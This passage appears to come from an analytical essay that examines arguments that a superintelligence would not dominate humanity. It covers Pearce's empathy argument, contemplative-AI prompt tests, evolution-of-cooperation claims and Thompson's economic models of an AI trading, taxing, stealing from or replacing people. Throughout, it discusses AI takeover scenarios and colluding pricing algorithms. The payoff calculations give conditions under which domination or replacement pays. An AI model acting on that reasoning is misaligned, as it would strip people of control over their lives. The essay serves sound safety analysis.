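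A less exotic possibility is that a superintelligence takes over to protect people. Many sensible moral views put great weight on preventing wars and epidemics. A superintelligence that held such a view, and expected humans to keep causing disasters, might conclude that it had a duty to take over, much as parents overrule small children.

*The Superwisdom Thesis* ends with an arrangement of this sort. The essay predicts that a superintelligence will see that eight billion people are too many for human nature to flourish. It will therefore support small "Self-Sustaining Isolated Societies" with limits on their technology, beginning with villages of 500 to 5,000 people. Under this plan, the population would fall through demographic and economic change and voluntary migration. The villagers would run their own affairs, but the essay gives humanity no say over the scheme as a whole. Although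 the essay insists that "This is not zoo-keeping", a superintelligence that held people to such a plan without their consent would dominate them, however much it admired them. Abecassis had already promoted these societies in more than 45 articles before predicting that a superintelligence would independently choose them.

The argument from moral truth therefore needs another premise, that the true morality forbids anyone to take lasting power over people without their consent. Kantians would accept this premise, but hedonistic utilitarians would accept the prohibition only where it led to more pleasure. Moral realism cannot settle the disagreement, because it is only the view that moral truths exist, whatever they are. If those truths do not depend on what humans think, humans cannot assume they will like what morality requires.

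## Whether understanding other minds rules out harming them

An ethics professor who answers every moral question correctly but cares about none of the answers may still not know what other people's suffering feels like. Pearce, a philosopher who hopes that biotechnology will abolish suffering, thinks this kind of ignorance explains how clever people can be cruel. He argues that a mind that had overcome it could not be cruel.

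### Feeling everyone's pain

The argument has five steps:

1. Experiences are part of the natural world, so there are facts about what they are like.
2. A complete intelligence would understand every part of the natural world, including experiences.
3. To understand a pain fully is to have it.
4. Whoever has a pain wants it to stop.
5. So a complete intelligence would want every creature's pain to stop, and would harm no one.

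Pearce calls such a mind a full-spectrum superintelligence. He admits that kindness and intelligence look unrelated at first, since some sociopaths score high on IQ tests and know perfectly well that their victims suffer. He replies that this knowledge is poor, because a sociopath can represent the formal side of another mind, such as what the victim will do next, but not how it feels to be the victim. Pearce thinks an adequate representation of agony has to capture the feeling.

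He believes most people have a milder form of the same defect, because everyone experiences the world as if it centred on them. Natural selection favoured this "egocentric delusion" because it helped genes spread. He still considers it a mistake about the world, and thinks a superintelligence would correct it as it would correct a mistake in astronomy. The argument doesn't need moral internalism, since the motive comes from the pain itself.

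Pearce's main example is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. Pearce says that nobody can wantonly hurt others if they feel the pain as their own. He imagines a superintelligence that has a much broader version of the condition and knows people's thoughts and feelings better than they do.

The example makes it plausible that someone else's pain could be as unpleasant as one's own. But a person who feels a stranger's pain can stop feeling it without helping the stranger, as when a synaesthete who can't bear to watch an injection looks away. A superintelligence could likewise stop sharing feelings, or it could painlessly kill the creatures that suffer. Pearce himself allows that it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", though he denies that it could wantonly hurt anyone.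 Someone who would rather stay human would have no say. So even if all five steps succeed, they exclude a cruel ruler but not a kind guardian that nobody can remove.

Pearce also expects that most people would find it traumatic to read each other's minds, and that society would collapse in acrimony if they could. He blames the ill-natured thoughts that humans evolved to have. He may be right, but then seeing into another mind is not enough to make someone kind, because the effect also depends on what that person already wants.

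In a comment on Pearce's essay, G Gordon Worley III objects that Pearce assumes a superintelligence would understand others as humans do, by modelling them with the same machinery it uses to model itself. A system with separate machinery for modelling other minds could predict pain without feeling any.

### Knowing about pain without having it

Pearce defended his view against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential proponent of the idea that superintelligence could destroy humanity. They argued in the comments under an introduction to decision theory on the forum LessWrong.

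Yudkowsky asked Pearce to consider how a paperclip maximiser works. The machine predicts the consequences of each available action and takes the one with the highest expected number of paperclips. It uses the same rule to decide whether to redesign itself. Human suffering affects its choice only by changing the expected number of paperclips, for instance because injured workers make fewer. If a machine can do these calculations, engineers can make it act on the result. Yudkowsky said Pearce could be right only if, at some stage, a fact determined what a mind does no matter how the mind works.

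Pearce answered that such a machine doesn't fully understand what it is doing. He said anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. If the machine came to feel pleasure and pain, he argued, it would have made a momentous discovery about the world. He could not see how its goal would survive this, because intelligent minds revise their basic assumptions when they meet surprising evidence.

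One commenter retorted that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood the appeal of paperclips. The serious point, which Yudkowsky also made, is that if understanding a motive requires having it, Pearce doesn't understand paperclip maximisers. A mind that fully understood everyone would also have to want whatever anyone wants, including what torturers want. Pearce has a partial answer, since he held that a rational agent would not arbitrarily favour a weaker preference over a stronger one, and a victim's desire for the torture to stop is normally stronger than the torturer's desire to continue. However, a mind could feel both desires without adopting a policy of acting on the stronger one.

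Pearce and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what knowledge is. For Yudkowsky, learning about the world means narrowing down the ways it could be, which makes it easier to predict. He thought a machine that had never been happy could understand everything about happiness, because it could work out exactly what a happy person would do, and even why philosophers write papers about how hard happiness is to describe.

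Pearce's side can reply that the machine still wouldn't know what happiness is like, just as someone blind from birth could learn all the physics of light and presumably not know what red looks like. That seems plausible, but the same person could design traffic lights and predict how drivers will respond to them, so the missing knowledge need not make much difference to what someone can do.

Another commenter suggested that the machine might feel pain after all. To predict a suffering person precisely, it might have to run something like a copy of that person's mind, and the copy would suffer. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. But the copy would not control the machine's decisions. The machine would use it to make predictions and go on making paperclips.

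Pearce could say that the machine as a whole still hasn't felt the pain. But if a pain counts as felt by the whole machine only when it influences the machine's choices, "understanding" pain already includes caring about it. The need to predict people then no longer explains why a highly intelligent machine would have that understanding.

Pearce himself raised a difficulty for the link between feeling and motive. He had heard that heroin brings bliss without desire, and he added that changing the balance of two brain systems can produce desire without pleasure. Yudkowsky replied that once the drug wears off, the thought of the bliss makes people want it again. Even so, if feeling and wanting depend on different parts of a human brain, a machine could have one without the other, whether by design or by accident.

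### What each side gives up

If Pearce is right that a paperclip maximiser lacks full understanding, Yudkowsky must give up his claim that there is nothing left for it to understand. But he can still hold that the machine could turn the world into paperclips, which is the claim that matters for safety.

Pearce accepts that someone might program an unfeeling "zombie" machine to convert the world's matter and energy into pure happiness or pure misery, "without the slightest insight into the significance of what it was doing". A commenter on his essay, algekalipso, agrees that a zombie AI could take over the world, even though it could not investigate unfamiliar kinds of experience.

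The argument therefore applies only to full-spectrum minds. A system could be a superintelligence in the ordinary sense without ever having felt anything, and nothing in the five steps gives such a system a reason to behave well. To reassure anyone about AI, Pearce would need to add the premise that the systems people build will be full-spectrum minds before they become powerful enough to take control.

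Pearce's own views make that premise hard to defend. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) maintains that digital computers are still zombies and that decades of faster chips have brought no progress towards digital consciousness. He expects full-spectrum minds to descend from humans who edit their own genes and combine their brains with narrower AI. He also considers unreformed human nature a bigger threat than rogue software. If he is right about computers, a superintelligence that runs on them will lack the understanding that was supposed to make it kind.

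The linking premise might still be true if zombies could never become very powerful. Pearce thinks that consciousness is fundamental to the success of biological minds, and asks why zombies couldn't improve themselves to full-spectrum superintelligence. But a zombie could be dangerous without reaching that level. Digital systems have also become far more capable since 2012, so if they are zombies, their lack of consciousness has not limited them much so far.

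### If the boundary between selves is an illusion

Algekalipso adds an argument from personal identity, which does not require a superintelligence to feel anyone's pain. Most people assume closed individualism, the view that each person is a single subject of experience, separate from all others, who lasts from birth to death. If this view is false, a superintelligence would not believe it, and would see no deep difference between its own future and anyone else's. It would then have no reason to favour itself and, if rational, would aim at the wellbeing of all sentient creatures.

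A mind that stops favouring itself might come to care about everyone equally, or about no one. The last step, to universal concern, therefore follows only if the mind cared about its own welfare to begin with and that concern spreads to others instead of disappearing along with the boundary between self and others. A human being would probably meet the first condition, but a machine might not.

The paperclip maximiser is a useful test because its goal is that paperclips exist, no matter who makes them. It would melt itself down if doing so added even one paperclip to the final total. Since it has never favoured itself, discovering that selves are an illusion would not change its plans. It protects itself while it is useful for making paperclips, but for that it only needs to know which machine is doing the work and does not need a theory of identity. People can also be ruthless without being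 selfish, as soldiers are when they give their lives for a war of conquest.

The argument works best against a superintelligence that wants power for its own enjoyment, but even then it could end up justifying domination. A mind that believed there were no other people might overrule everyone without thinking it wrong, much as a dieter locks the biscuits away from a later self. People who object to domination usually rely on the separateness of persons, because that separateness gives each person a say over their own life.

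### Building the insight in

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, take a similar idea from Buddhism but expect designers to build it into the machine. They think rules and supervision may fail once a system is smarter than its supervisors. They propose instead giving the system an accurate view of reality early on, hoping that it will keep confirming this view and that compassion will follow from it.

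They base this view on four principles. Mindfulness means the system watches its own processing so it can notice a harmful new subgoal before acting on it. Emptiness means it treats all its beliefs and goals as provisional, because nothing has a fixed essence. Non-duality means it regards the line between self and other as a useful mental construct that isn't fundamental. Boundless care means it cares equally about the flourishing of all beings.

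Laukkonen and colleagues suggest several ways to build these in. Designers could write them into the system's architecture, include them in a written constitution that guides its training, or reward it for reasoning in accordance with them. For the first route they use active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which a mind forms beliefs and acts so as to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. To represent emptiness, they add a number α that controls how heavily the system relies on its prior beliefs. Minimising their formula leads to this rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

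new belief ∝ fit with the evidence × (prior belief)<sup>α</sup>

With α = 1, this is the standard rule for learning from evidence. Suppose a system starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its current goal is the right one, then meets evidence that counts against the goal by 20 to 1. With α = 1, the odds are still about 5 to 1 in favour of the goal. With α = 0.5, the starting odds shrink to about 10 to 1, and the same evidence brings them to about 2 to 1 against it.

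A low α could stop a machine from becoming fixated on paperclips, provided it treats its goal as something evidence can count against. But a low α also makes the machine hold good convictions less firmly. If it had learned that people should govern themselves, a skilled manipulator might talk it out of that belief.

Laukkonen and colleagues are also more cautious than Pearce about how much insight can do. They warn of "cold wisdom", in which someone grasps emptiness or non-duality as a concept but does not become compassionate. They add boundless care because those two principles may not be enough to produce benevolent motives. In their formula for care, the system gives extra weight to signs of other beings' distress, which would be unnecessary if seeing through the boundary between selves were enough. They speculate that care could emerge naturally in a system that fully understood its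 place among conscious beings, but they acknowledge that little direct evidence links non-dual insight to kindness even in humans.

### What the prompts achieved

So far, Laukkonen and colleagues have tested the principles only by putting them into prompts. One test used 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each request seven times, once with no addition and once with each of six contemplative prompts. GPT-4o then graded all the answers out of 100.

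| Prompt | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Reflection on prior beliefs | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The gain from emptiness alone was not statistically significant, but the other five gains were. All four principles together had an effect size of *d* = 0.96, meaning that the two averages differed by nearly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Researchers usually consider an effect above 0.8 large.

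However, it is unclear how much of the gain concerns safety. The grading instructions gave 40 per cent of the marks for depth of wisdom, an empathetic tone and constructive guidance, and the prompts asked for much the same things. If GPT-4o followed the stated weights, an average rise of 38 points on those three criteria would account for the whole gain, even if the answers were no less harmful. In one example, a student asks for help cheating on a test. The unmodified model declines in one sentence. With the boundless care prompt, it also declines, but adds sympathy and advice on studying.

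Other examples do show a difference in substance. When asked for the easiest way to impugn someone's character, the unmodified model began by explaining how, while the model with the full contemplative prompt suggested respectful dialogue. The test lacks an equally long prompt that asks for careful, considerate answers without any Buddhist ideas. The closest is the prompt for reflection on prior beliefs, which asks about biases, possible harms and ethical considerations but also includes a reminder to hold beliefs lightly. It produced about three-fifths of the largest gain, so ordinary ethical reflection may explain much of the improvement.

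The other test used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Laukkonen and colleagues report that contemplative prompts increased both cooperation and the players' joint reward, with effect sizes (*d*) above 7. Studies of people almost never find effects that large. The size is probably partly because runs of one model with the same prompt tend to turn out alike, which makes the standard deviation small and *d* very large. The result is good evidence that the prompts reliably changed the model's play, but it doesn't show why.

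Neither test shows that a machine would arrive at these insights by itself, because the prompts supplied them. The non-duality prompt used on the safety benchmark instructs the model to avoid adversarial behaviour and explains that harming others "ultimately harms the unified whole", so the model had only to follow the instruction. Researchers can prompt for selfishness just as easily. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of selfish and competitive behaviour as well as altruistic and cooperative behaviour. Laukkonen and colleagues call their own prompting "extrinsic" and hope to build the principles in more deeply. Success would show that designers can make a machine compassionate, which would be very useful, but not that a machine would become compassionate if its designers didn't try to make it so.

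To test that claim, researchers would have to leave the principles out of the prompts and the training and see whether more capable systems act on them more often. This would be difficult with language models, because their training data already includes a lot of writing about Buddhism.

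## Whether cooperation always beats conquest

A machine with no compassion might still leave people alone if conquest were a bad policy, and several writers argue that it is. Some appeal to the history of life, in which organisms that cooperated have repeatedly outdone those that did not. The economist Henry Thompson argues that even a selfish superintelligence would usually get more out of people by trading with them or taxing them than by taking everything they own.

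### Life as a series of mergers

The biologist Lynn Margulis championed symbiogenesis, the theory that different organisms sometimes merge into a more complex one. The best-known example is the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that releases energy from food. Its ancestor was a free-living bacterium that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. The two came to depend on each other, and all animals, plants and fungi descend from the pair.

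Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, applies the theory to intelligence. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) summarises his view that life and AI are both based on computation, and that both become more complex and intelligent through symbiotic cooperation. Part of his evidence comes from simulations that begin in pure randomness. According to a talk abstract, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), "digital life" can evolve in these simulations. It does so more through small self-copying entities merging into progressively bigger ones than through random mutation and selection, the mechanism biologists usually emphasise.

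Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, presents AI as the latest "major evolutionary transition". The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry use this term for rare events such as the origin of complex cells, insect colonies and human language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution, which he describes as a symbiosis between humans and heat engines. He thinks AI joins people and electronics in a similar way. He also counts today's models as human intelligence, because they distil what humanity collectively knows.

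He also expects smarter agents to cooperate more. The announcement of his talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center cites his group's research on AI systems that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When these systems model one another, they cooperate more than classical game theory, which assumes selfish players, would predict. According to the announcement, such cooperation can set off "intelligence explosions", which it compares to the link between group size and brain size in highly social animals.

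As a reason not to fear a superintelligence, the argument runs:

1. The great advances in life and intelligence came from cooperation between parties that merged.
2. AI is another such merger, between people and machines.
3. So a superintelligence will develop as humanity's partner and will not conquer it.

The first premise fits some transitions better than others. The complex cell arose from a merger of unrelated organisms, but the cells of an animal all descend from one fertilised egg, and the workers in an ant colony are mostly sisters. These cells and workers sacrifice themselves for the whole because they share its genes. People and machines are unrelated, so only transitions of the first kind bear on them.

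### What becomes of the partners

Even a successful merger may leave one party with no independence. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count this loss as part of a major transition, after which entities that could once reproduce by themselves can do so only as parts of a larger whole. Human mitochondria keep just 37 genes. Most of their ancestor's other genes either disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

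Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that "dependency is vulnerability." He contrasts New Yorkers with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food. City-dwellers, he writes, could no more survive alone than a single cell of the body could. He also imagines a nuclear weapon exploding high above the United States and destroying its electronics. He argues that the country would have coped in 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, but that today mass death would follow.

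If a merger with a superintelligence left people as dependent on it as they now are on the electricity grid, with no way to remove it, it could interfere in their lives whenever it chose. That would be domination even if the merger made everyone richer. Mergers of this kind are therefore no evidence against domination.

A defender can point out that older forms of life are still here. Complex cells did not replace bacteria, as Agüera y Arcas notes, and social insects did not replace solitary ones. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with him, Benjamin Bratton adds that everything that came before us is still inside us. But bacteria survived outside the merger, in the many places where complex cells had no advantage, and a superintelligence might leave few such places. The mitochondrion survived inside the complex cell, but it can no longer live on its own. Counting survivors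 also leaves out the lineages that met a stronger competitor and died out.

Farming shows how mixed the results can be. Agüera y Arcas describes it as a new network of interdependence between humans, animals and plants. Cattle have done well by headcount, with more than a billion alive today, but people decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627.

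Some close associations benefit only one side. The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* grows through a crab's body like a root system. The crab stops reproducing and tends the barnacle's eggs as if they were its own. The symbiosis is extremely close, and neither animal could be said to have conquered the other by force, but the relationship harms the crab.

### Whom the cooperators leave out

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defends a broader version of the idea. He described his July 2023 post *Why the Good Guys Will Usually Win* as a sketch of an argument. He repeats the claim in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), where he traces good and evil partly to two kinds of natural selection. Selection among individuals favours those who look after themselves, while selection among groups favours tribes whose members make sacrifices for one another. On his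 account, the first alone produces tigers, the second alone produces ants, and humans are an unstable mixture of the two.

Ants complicate the optimistic view that cooperation always beats conquest, because they cooperate almost perfectly within a colony and many species use that cooperation to wage war on other colonies. If cooperation evolved because it helps one group beat another, cooperators may win *by* conquest. The notebook page *Ethics, Game Theory and Biology* (2001) repeats an observation at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, that even a band of robbers must observe certain moral principles among themselves or perish, but the robbers' victims gain nothing from this.

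In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel also observes that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to have more compassion, and that human compassion extends further still. He accepts the orthogonality thesis in theory and agrees that nothing can guarantee a good outcome. He claims only that certain kinds of minds tend to develop certain kinds of values.

The comparison has some force, but mammals also nurse their young, which would favour warmth regardless of intelligence. Octopuses are clever and mostly solitary, and some eat each other. Humans have used their intelligence to widen their sympathies and also to build factory farms. Under Goertzel's own theory of evil, minds, companies and nations usually go bad when they struggle with others over limited resources. Superintelligences competing for chips and electricity would be in that position.

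*The Natural Alliance of Everyone Else*, by NonZeroSumJames, argues that heroes win because they can rely on their friends, while a villain who wants to subjugate everyone can trust no one. This limited human tyrants, who needed generals and tax collectors and had to fear them all. But an essay on the economics site Econlib points out that a reputation for mistreating people drives away a merchant's customers but helps a ruler, because frightened subjects obey. A superintelligence might not even need obedient subjects, because it could staff its government with copies of itself.

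Good values could also have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" values, a possibility Carlsmith (2025) considers in the talk *Can goodness compete?*. An agent that cares only about consuming and spreading doesn't have to spend resources on parks, art or the welfare of its neighbours, so it may grow faster than one that does.

Even if cooperation wins, it still matters who belongs to the winning alliance. A review essay in Inference describes two conditions under which natural selection favours cooperation: mutual benefit and shared genes. Humans meet the first condition only as long as they have something to offer. A rough equivalent of shared genes would be shared goals, which copies of one AI have with each other but may not have with people.

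AI systems can already cooperate in ways that harm people. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. This cooperation succeeds for the sellers, but their customers pay more. A party excluded from cooperation may still live comfortably, as pets do, but have no say in what is done to it, as when humans cooperate to have cats neutered.

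### Defection as a kind of cancer

*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* describes cooperation as a "convergent attractor", meaning a state that complex systems tend to settle into from many starting points. The essay draws on the biologist Michael Levin, who sees goal-directed behaviour at every level of the body, from cells to organs. On this view, a cancer cell has lost its connection to the larger network and gone back to looking after itself. The essay describes a paperclip maximiser as the same kind of pathology, which is rare and should become rarer as intelligence increases.

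The analogy with cancer works only if the AI depends on humanity as a tumour depends on its host. Most tumours die with their host, but one contagious cancer of dogs has survived for thousands of years by passing from animal to animal. A defector can therefore outlive its host if it has another way to survive, as a superintelligence would if it ran its own power stations and chip factories.

The healthy body is also an odd model for a free society. Its cells cooperate partly because those that don't are eliminated. A damaged cell receives signals to destroy itself, and immune cells kill many that don't. This does cells no injustice, since they have no plans of their own, but a superintelligence that kept human society working in the same way would dominate it completely.

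The essay also argues that defection benefits only agents that can't see far ahead, because an agent that could foresee everything would know that betrayal leads to the collapse of the system that sustains it. This is a good reason for restraint as long as the agent needs the system. But an agent with excellent foresight would also know when it would no longer need the system, and could wait until then to defect.

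The essay anticipates this kind of reply and argues that the reply assumes final goals separate from a system's understanding of the world, whereas language models learn facts and values from the same human writing. It therefore limits its prediction to superintelligence descended from language models. As evidence, it says that "uncensored" models, which hobbyists make by training away a model's safety behaviour, are reliably less capable than the originals. But careless retraining of any kind can damage a model, so the loss of ability doesn't show that the model's intelligence depended on its ethics. The human writing that models learn from is also full of successful conquerors, many of whom come across as heroes. Experiments can test whether smarter AI agents in fact betray one another less.

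The history of life can also support the opposite forecast. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine* replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more, so the development of AI is closer to domestication. If so, it is hard to infer much from natural evolution in either direction. Domestication produced both dogs and fighting cocks, because breeders wanted different traits.

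### Training in a world that does not react

Trivedi and colleagues examine how developers build AI and reach a much less hopeful conclusion than the forum essay. A language model first learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers then adjust it using a reward model, a fixed program that scores its answers, and test it on fixed sets of questions. No one changes their behaviour in response to the model at any stage. Trivedi and colleagues call a superintelligence produced by such training "solipsistic".

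They find this way of working assumes that the environment is independent of what the AI does, that the world after release will resemble the training data, and that other agents can be treated as objects to predict rather than players who will respond.

The usual mathematical framework builds in the first assumption. An AI's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and a function *P* gives the probability that an action *a* in a situation *s* leads to a new situation *s′*. In this framework, *P* stays the same whatever π is. After release, however, people notice the policy and adjust to it, so the true probabilities become *P*<sub>π</sub>, which depend on the policy, and the AI performs differently than it did in training. Trivedi and colleagues add that the harder the AI exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason people have to abandon that pattern. They call this the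 self-undermining property of one-sided optimisation.

One example is set in San Francisco on a Friday evening in 2027. Three competing AI booking services make phantom reservations to guarantee their own users a table. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although each system does its job perfectly, hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

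Trivedi and colleagues treat cooperation as the process by which a society settles on a good equilibrium and avoids bad ones. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and most social situations have several. They think a solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative, because skill at fixed tasks does not teach an AI to take part in settling on a good equilibrium.

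This casts doubt on the idea that intelligence automatically brings cooperation, and it concerns the same kind of systems that *Attractor Basins* is optimistic about. It is less convincing as a forecast of what a superintelligence would fail to understand. Human writing describes many people reacting to one another, and a mind far better than any human at social reasoning could presumably work out that people would react to it too. But it could use that knowledge to outmanoeuvre them, as a chess player does by anticipating an opponent's replies.

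The self-undermining property implies that an AI's tricks for exploiting people will stop working, but this protects people only if they can adapt in time. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and customs take months or years to change. As a remedy, they propose training and testing AI among partners that respond to it. If that works, cooperation depends on how people build the system, which an argument from the structure of reality denies.

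### Trade, tax and theft

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight, and doesn't assume any tendency to cooperate. The superintelligence's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson examines four situations to see when it would take everything.

In the first, people can still punish the AI, for instance by cutting off its electricity. The AI first chooses whether to trade or steal, and people then either do nothing or punish it. The AI gains the most, *S*, if it steals and goes unpunished. It gains a smaller amount, *E*, from trading, and it loses if it steals and is punished. People do best when the AI trades. If it steals, they suffer a harm *H* if they let it go, or *C* if they punish it. If *C* is less than *H*, the threat to punish is credible, so the AI trades. If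 *C* is greater, people will back down, so the AI steals.

Thompson notes that people may rationally put up with small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. He doesn't pursue the implication that a superintelligence could take control through a long series of steps, none of them bad enough to be worth resisting.

Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals in other regions. People can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI now has a third option, to "skim", which means taking only as much as people will tolerate without leaving. The game repeats forever, with these payoffs to the AI in each period:

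- *S* if it steals everything
- *T* if it skims
- *s* after people have fled
- *E* if it trades

Here *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, so the AI never trades. People lose least when the AI skims, more when they live under the rival, and most when they stay and the AI steals everything. So if it ever steals everything, they leave for good.

The AI's choice depends on its patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the value today of one unit of income in the next period. An AI with δ = 0.9 hardly minds waiting, while one with δ = 0.1 cares about little except the present. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth *S* now plus δ*s*/(1 − δ) later. The AI skims if

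δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

It does not take the extra income available today if the discounted income it would lose next period is at least as large.

Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". It requires that the rivals want people to come and don't collude to stop competing for them. Pricing algorithms have already learned to collude.

The third model removes the rivals, so people have no escape. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a dictator who controls a whole country has an "encompassing interest" in what it produces. If the AI takes everything, people have no reason to go on producing, and its income falls from *S* to *s*. If it taxes them moderately instead, it collects *T* every period. The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming. Thompson expects a superintelligence to satisfy it, because a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan and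 most of its existence lies in the future. He warns that making AI short-sighted to stop it from seeking power could make a powerful AI more predatory. A patient AI might even commit to a fixed tax schedule, because people who trust the schedule would produce more.

Thompson describes this AI as a "rational autocrat". It spares people but dominates them completely, and in the model they have no choices left to make. He extends the reasoning to slavery, arguing that a rational slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. He doesn't claim that rule by such an AI would be good, only that it would be better than catastrophe. His argument gives some reason to expect that people would survive and escape pointless cruelty, but the AI has reason to treat them this way only because it controls what they produce.

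Thompson mentions one earlier argument that the takeover itself might not happen. The economist Joshua Gans suggested in 2018 that a paperclip maximiser might not try to seize all resources, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs it might not be able to control. Thompson sets this aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control them. An AI that had solved its own alignment problem, or that could use exact copies of itself, would face less risk in delegating.

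In the last model, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so the prospect of future taxes cannot restrain it. People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then steal what little they have, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. Its payoffs rank *S* > *E* > *I* > *s*, where *S* comes from stealing a large surplus, *E* from buying zinc, *I* from ignoring people, and *s* from robbing them when they have almost nothing. People who accept the payment keep their promise to make zinc because they would otherwise lose what they had. Since the zinc arrives late, the AI discounts *E* by a factor β. It pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I* and otherwise ignores them.

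Thompson's payoffs suggest that this is not the bleakest case for humanity, although he presents it that way. If the AI is patient, people get the full benefit of trade, their best outcome in any of the models. If it isn't, they live at subsistence level but nobody robs them. Both outcomes seem better than paying tax to a monopolist forever, because in the model people can refuse to produce and the AI cannot force them. Real slave-owners used violence to make people work instead of paying in advance for next year's harvest, and a superintelligence too strong for any government to punish could do the same.

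Thompson argues that taking everything is the AI's best policy only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted.

### When people can be replaced

None of the four models lets the AI replace human producers with machines. A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters.

Suppose the AI can either take everything now, which yields 100 and leaves nothing for later, or tax people 30 in every period, starting now. Taxing is worth 30/(1 − δ), where δ is the AI's discount factor. This is at least 100 if δ is 0.7 or more, so a patient AI taxes people, as Thompson predicts.

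Now suppose that it can also pay a one-time cost of 40 to replace human producers, and then earn 50 a period from the next period on. Replacement is worth

−40 + 50δ/(1 − δ)

This is more than 30/(1 − δ) if 90δ > 70, so replacement wins once δ is above about 0.78.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax forever | Replace people | AI's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 10 | Take everything |
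| 0.75 | 100 | 120 | 110 | Tax |
| 0.9 | 100 | 300 | 410 | Replace |

Only a moderately patient AI keeps taxing people. Patience protects people up to a point, but a more patient AI will pay now to replace them with machines that bring in more later. If Thompson is right that a digital mind would be extremely patient, it would be the kind most likely to replace people.

Replacement beats taxation for a sufficiently patient AI whenever machines would bring in more than taxes do. Let *K* be the cost of replacement and *R* the income per period from machines. Replacement is then better when δ > (*T* + *K*)/(*R* + *K*), and this threshold is below 1 whenever *R* is greater than *T*. Cheaper machines lower the threshold. If replacement costs 10 instead of 40, taxing is not the AI's best choice at any level of patience.

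The illustration also assumes, in people's favor, that an AI that replaces them leaves their property alone. If the AI could take everything and build the machines in the same period, it would receive 60 at once and 50 in each later period, which is better for it than taxation at any discount factor.

An AI that replaced people as producers wouldn't necessarily kill them, and might just lose interest in them. But it would no longer have Thompson's reason to keep them alive and productive. His three conditions therefore need a fourth, because a far-sighted AI can also be dangerous if it has no further use for human work.

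### Comparative advantage and its limits

Thompson argues in a footnote that a superintelligence would continue to need people because of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to do a task.

Suppose that in an hour the AI could either smelt ten kilograms of zinc or do engineering work worth $1,000, while a person could either smelt one kilogram or do engineering work worth $1. Each kilogram then costs the AI $100 in lost engineering, but costs the person only $1. Both gain if the AI sticks to engineering and buys its zinc from people for between $1 and $100 per kilogram. Thompson similarly suggests that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power, such as designing nanomachines, and would leave mundane tasks like producing zinc to humans.

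The principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it shows only that trade is better for both sides than no trade, not that trade is better for the AI than theft. In Thompson's second and third models, it isn't. He uses the principle to explain why there would be human output worth taxing.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people could live on what they earned. When tractors arrived, horses still had a comparative advantage in some farm jobs, but they needed pasture and feed. Once these cost more than the work was worth, farmers stopped breeding horses. People likewise need land, food and energy, which an AI could use for other things.

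The footnote's reasoning also depends on the AI's processing power being scarce. A superintelligence could design a simple robot once and build as many as it wanted, and the robots would smelt zinc without taking up its time. If they did so for 50 cents a kilogram, the AI would have no reason to pay people more than that, however valuable its own time was. It could also build more computers, which would make its time less scarce. Comparative advantage could protect people for a while, perhaps a long while if robots and factories are slow to build, but it does not guarantee lasting protection.

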